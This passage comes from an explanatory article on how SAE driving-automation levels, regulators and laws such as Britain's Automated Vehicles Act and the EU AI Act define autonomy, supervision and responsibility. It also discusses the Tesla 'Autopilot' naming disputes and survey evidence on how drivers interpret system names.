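| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person, who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

At level 2 the driver must watch constantly and step in without waiting for a warning. At level 3 the person can stop watching, but must take over if the system prompts them or if something has obviously broken, such as the suspension. A level 4 system can bring the car to safety by itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder and turning on the hazard lights, so the passenger can sleep.

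The user's power to switch the system off also depends on the level. Up to level 3, the system disengages as soon as the user asks. At levels 4 and 5, it may wait until it has stopped the car safely or someone is driving.

The manufacturer assigns a driving system's level according to the system's design, and SAE says no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A person who falls asleep in a level 3 car still has the role of standing by to take over. A prototype designed for level 4 stays at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. An investigator can therefore use the level to determine who was supposed to be watching, but needs other evidence to determine whether anyone was watching.

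SAE leaves out of its scale systems that act only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control. They work without the driver's approval, but the driver's role stays the same. Even specialists can misapply this exclusion. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scale, puts "lane keeping assistance" at level 1, but SAE uses that name for a momentary correction and excludes it. The paper describes a system that keeps the car centred in its lane, which would be level 1 if it steered continuously.

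### Hard roads and easy roads

The level doesn't show how difficult the driving is. Engineers design a system for particular conditions, including the type of road, weather, light, speed and area, which SAE calls its "operational design domain". Two adaptive cruise controls can both be level 1 even if one works only on fast roads and the other only in slow traffic. SAE therefore says that an accurate description of a system at levels 1 to 4 must give both the level and the conditions.

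Driverless airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades. They follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everyone else out, so they were fairly easy to design. SAE contrasts them with a level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, and needs much more advanced technology despite its lower level.

The contrast with the shuttle is even clearer for a level 2 car. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a point-to-point driver-assistance system in selected Californian cities from December 2026. A car that drives across a city may meet cyclists, roadworks and badly parked vans. If it steers and controls its speed but the driver has to supervise, it is at level 2, however well it copes. The shuttle is at level 4 because nobody has to supervise it, although it could not drive through those streets.

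SAE therefore says that the levels do not rank systems by merit or technical sophistication, and it rejects fractions such as "level 2.5". But Kim and colleagues find that people still treat the levels as a ranking. The numbering encourages this, and the step from level 4 to level 5 partly justifies it, because the passenger's duties stay the same and only the range of conditions grows. SAE concedes that it "collapses these two axes", duties and conditions, for simplicity. A level 5 car can handle more roads than a level 4 car, but a level 4 car may handle far fewer than a level 2 car.

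### Why SAE avoids "autonomous"

SAE advises against calling driving systems "autonomous" because people apply the word inconsistently. Some use it only for level 5 and others for every level. Some American states have defined it to cover roughly level 3 and above. Robotics researchers originally used it for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but it gradually became another word for "automated".

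SAE's other objections concern independence. It considers a car that relies on outside sources for important data to be cooperative, so calling the car "autonomous" would hide that dependence. It also objects that autonomy in law means self-government, while even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands. This objection resembles the ISO/IEC requirement that an autonomous system be able to change its own goal.

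SAE also rejects "self-driving", which can mean that no driver is present, that nobody in the car is driving, or that a system is doing any part of the driving. It prefers to describe the driving as automated, rather than the vehicle, because one car can offer both level 1 cruise control and level 4 valet parking.

Other organisations have kept the term "autonomous" but defined it more narrowly. Kim and colleagues describe a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute with three modes. In "assisted" driving, the driver keeps full responsibility. In "automated" driving, the vehicle has responsibility until it signals the driver to take over, and in "autonomous" driving, the driver never needs to take over. This scheme separates "automated" from "autonomous" by what the person must do, whereas Scharre and Horowitz separate them by how sophisticated the machine is.

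The short descriptions in SAE International's September 2026 edition are clearer than the old ones. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". Level 4 is described as automated driving under defined conditions, with no human driving needed to mitigate risk. A driver can tell from these descriptions whether to watch the road, which was hard to tell from "partial" or "high".

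### What drivers infer from a name

The best-known evidence that names mislead comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers. In late 2018 it surveyed 2,005 drivers about the names of five level 2 systems (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). The researchers gave each driver two of the names, chosen at random, with no brands or other information, and asked whether various activities would be safe while the system was on.

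| Name | Thought it safe to take hands off the wheel |
|---|---|
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 48% |
| ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | 33% |
| Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | 27% |
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 27% |
| Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura) | 21% |

About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap between the top two is roughly three times the usual margin of error. More people also thought it was safe to read or text with Autopilot than with the other systems, and 6% thought they could nap while using it, compared with 3% for the others.

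Super Cruise got a low figure although it was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, and instead used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. A name can therefore make people too cautious as well as too trusting. The survey can't fully separate the word "Autopilot" from Tesla's reputation, because many participants had probably heard of the system. Made-up names would be a better test of the word itself.

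Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harms and colleagues, in which drivers felt less responsible for safe driving when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist" or "assistant". Before any level 3 car had reached the European market, 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car. News reports and advertisements could have caused this confusion as easily as system names.

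The evidence above is about beliefs, and there is much less evidence about crashes. IIHS lists three fatal Tesla crashes, in 2016, 2018 and 2019, in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The crashes show that people misused the system, but those drivers may have known that they were supposed to pay attention. To link a name to crashes, researchers would need to compare drivers who used the same software under different names.

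A better name also wouldn't teach drivers what to watch for. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and said what its assistance features were doing. Most of those without training had trouble telling when the lane centring had switched itself off. Many who were given a short introduction could tell, but often couldn't explain why it had switched off.

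### Tesla's names in California and Europe

In November 2023, without waiting for evidence about crashes, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of advertising its cars as if they could drive autonomously. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website about a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars could not make such trips.

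A judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. That December, California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the department agreed both names were misleading but had reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before its dealer licence suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

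Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and so avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It is still contesting the finding in court. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla says the department "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser and disputes the proof about consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. No judgment had been reported by early December.

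In a separate federal case, buyers sued Tesla over its claim that cars sold since October 2016 contained all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because they had not shown that every buyer had seen the claim, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The court did not decide whether the claim was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

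The two cases concern different meanings of "self-driving". The buyers complain about capability, saying the cars they paid for cannot do what Tesla promised. The DMV complains mainly about supervision. A car that turns, changes lanes and parks does drive itself in one sense, but a customer who knows this could still wrongly conclude that nobody needs to watch.

Adding "(Supervised)" corrects that conclusion but makes the name seem to contradict itself. In Europe, Tesla has gone further and renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", as The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* reports, and drivers remain responsible for errors. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) says the company was trying to secure approval for the system.

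Researchers could use the name change to study behaviour, by comparing how often new European owners ignore attention warnings with how often owners ignored them under the old name. They would have to account for software updates and for people who had known the old name for years.

### Britain asks whether anyone must monitor

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the word "autonomously" but defines it by supervision. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A level 2 car fails this test however well it drives. An empty taxi also fails if an employee in a control room is watching the road through its cameras, ready to brake.

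A car can pass the test even with a person in the driver's seat who only has to respond to a request to take over, because standing by is different from monitoring. While the system is driving, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. The company that has accepted responsibility for the system is answerable instead.

A system's sophistication matters in a separate safety test. Ministers can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously both safely and legally, and the Act ties their safety principles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A slow shuttle with simple software could pass if its route were easy enough, but even a sophisticated system could not if it still needed a watchful driver. Separating the tests is sensible because the supervision test determines who is responsible, while the safety test determines whether the car may be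 on the road.

The Act also lets ministers reserve particular words for authorised vehicles and makes it an offence for businesses to confuse drivers about whether a car can safely travel autonomously. A prosecutor could therefore check an advertisement against a legal definition instead of arguing about the ordinary meaning of "self-driving".

*Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability for harm by AI agents, uses the Act as a case study and proposes a scale of autonomy for agents. The idea that responsibility should move to a company when users no longer have to watch could also apply to a coding agent. The safety standard would be harder to apply because drivers share one set of traffic rules, while an agent might do tasks as different as repairing a website and negotiating a contract.

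### Two tests in European Union law

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 also defines autonomous mobile machinery by the human's role. The machinery must have a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator", but it doesn't have to learn or plan. A warehouse cart that follows a magnetic strip and stops when its bumper touches something could qualify.

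The regulation provides for a supervisor who receives information from the machine at a distance and can stop it. An "autonomous" cart, in the sense of one that works without permanent interaction, may therefore have a human on the loop.

The bidt entry on autonomous systems criticises the definition because, under it, a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of its essential safety functions failed. If the cart's bumper broke, it would be more natural to call the cart autonomous but unsafe. Regulators can avoid this odd result by applying the definition to the mode the manufacturer designed, as SAE does with its levels, but wording that separated autonomy from safety would be better.

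The EU's AI Act uses a different test. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after release, but doesn't have to.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, the autonomy condition excludes only systems that depend on full manual involvement. Software that waits for a person to type something in and then produces an answer by itself has some independence, which is enough. A coding agent that asks permission before every command therefore meets the condition, as does one that runs all night. The stricter ISO/IEC definition would exclude both agents.

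The ability to infer does most of the work. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules that people have laid down for carrying out operations automatically. The Commission gives several examples of software that falls outside:

- a database program that sorts or filters records by criteria somebody has set
- a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula
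- a forecast that takes last week's average temperature as tomorrow's.

Any of these could run for months with nobody watching. The boundary isn't simply one of difficulty, since chess programs like this one can beat most people. Nor does it separate learning systems from programmed ones, because the guidelines include older expert systems that reason from knowledge people encoded by hand. The guidelines also exclude some uses of established statistical methods on the ground that they don't go beyond basic data processing, while acknowledging that these methods can infer. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on inference. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could draw the line elsewhere.

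### The hotel pump under EU law

The hotel's unwatched roof pump doesn't legally count as an AI system, because its float and switch carry out a rule that a person designed. It doesn't count as autonomous mobile machinery either, because it stays where the installer put it.

The pump is still machinery, because the regulation covers powered assemblies with moving parts in general. Its manufacturer must therefore assess its risks and design the controls so that a fault doesn't create a hazard. If a defective float floods a guest's room, the guest can claim for ruined clothes under product liability law without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The hotel can't use that law for damage to property it uses only for business, and would have to rely on its contract or insurance.

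None of these rules requires the hotel to post a night watch. The AI Act can require human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as a learning program that protects a town's water supply as a safety component. The program's designers would have to make sure that a person could oversee and stop it. That duty would not apply if the water company used a float switch for the same job, although a flood would be just as bad.

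Bringing the float switch under the AI Act would probably do little to close this apparent gap. Many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as checking training data, would serve no purpose for a switch. Human oversight would not necessarily help either, as Taum Sauk shows. Properly installed sensors would have prevented that disaster, and installing them falls under ordinary engineering rules and inspections. The exclusion is reasonable for physical machines as long as somebody enforces those rules.

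The case is weaker for simple software that controls no machine, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't cover it, though other laws cover some of it. EU financial rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have limits that prevent erroneous orders, whether or not the algorithm is AI. Knight Capital lacked checks of this kind. Data protection law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It could apply to a housing office's program that rejects every application with a missing form, even though the program is far too simple to count as AI.

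The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an office whose clerk approves the program's rejections in batches without reading them might say that a human made the decisions. Guidance from European data protection authorities addresses this by requiring a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. An inspector would therefore have to find out what the clerk can see, how long the clerk spends on each case, and how often the clerk has overruled the program.
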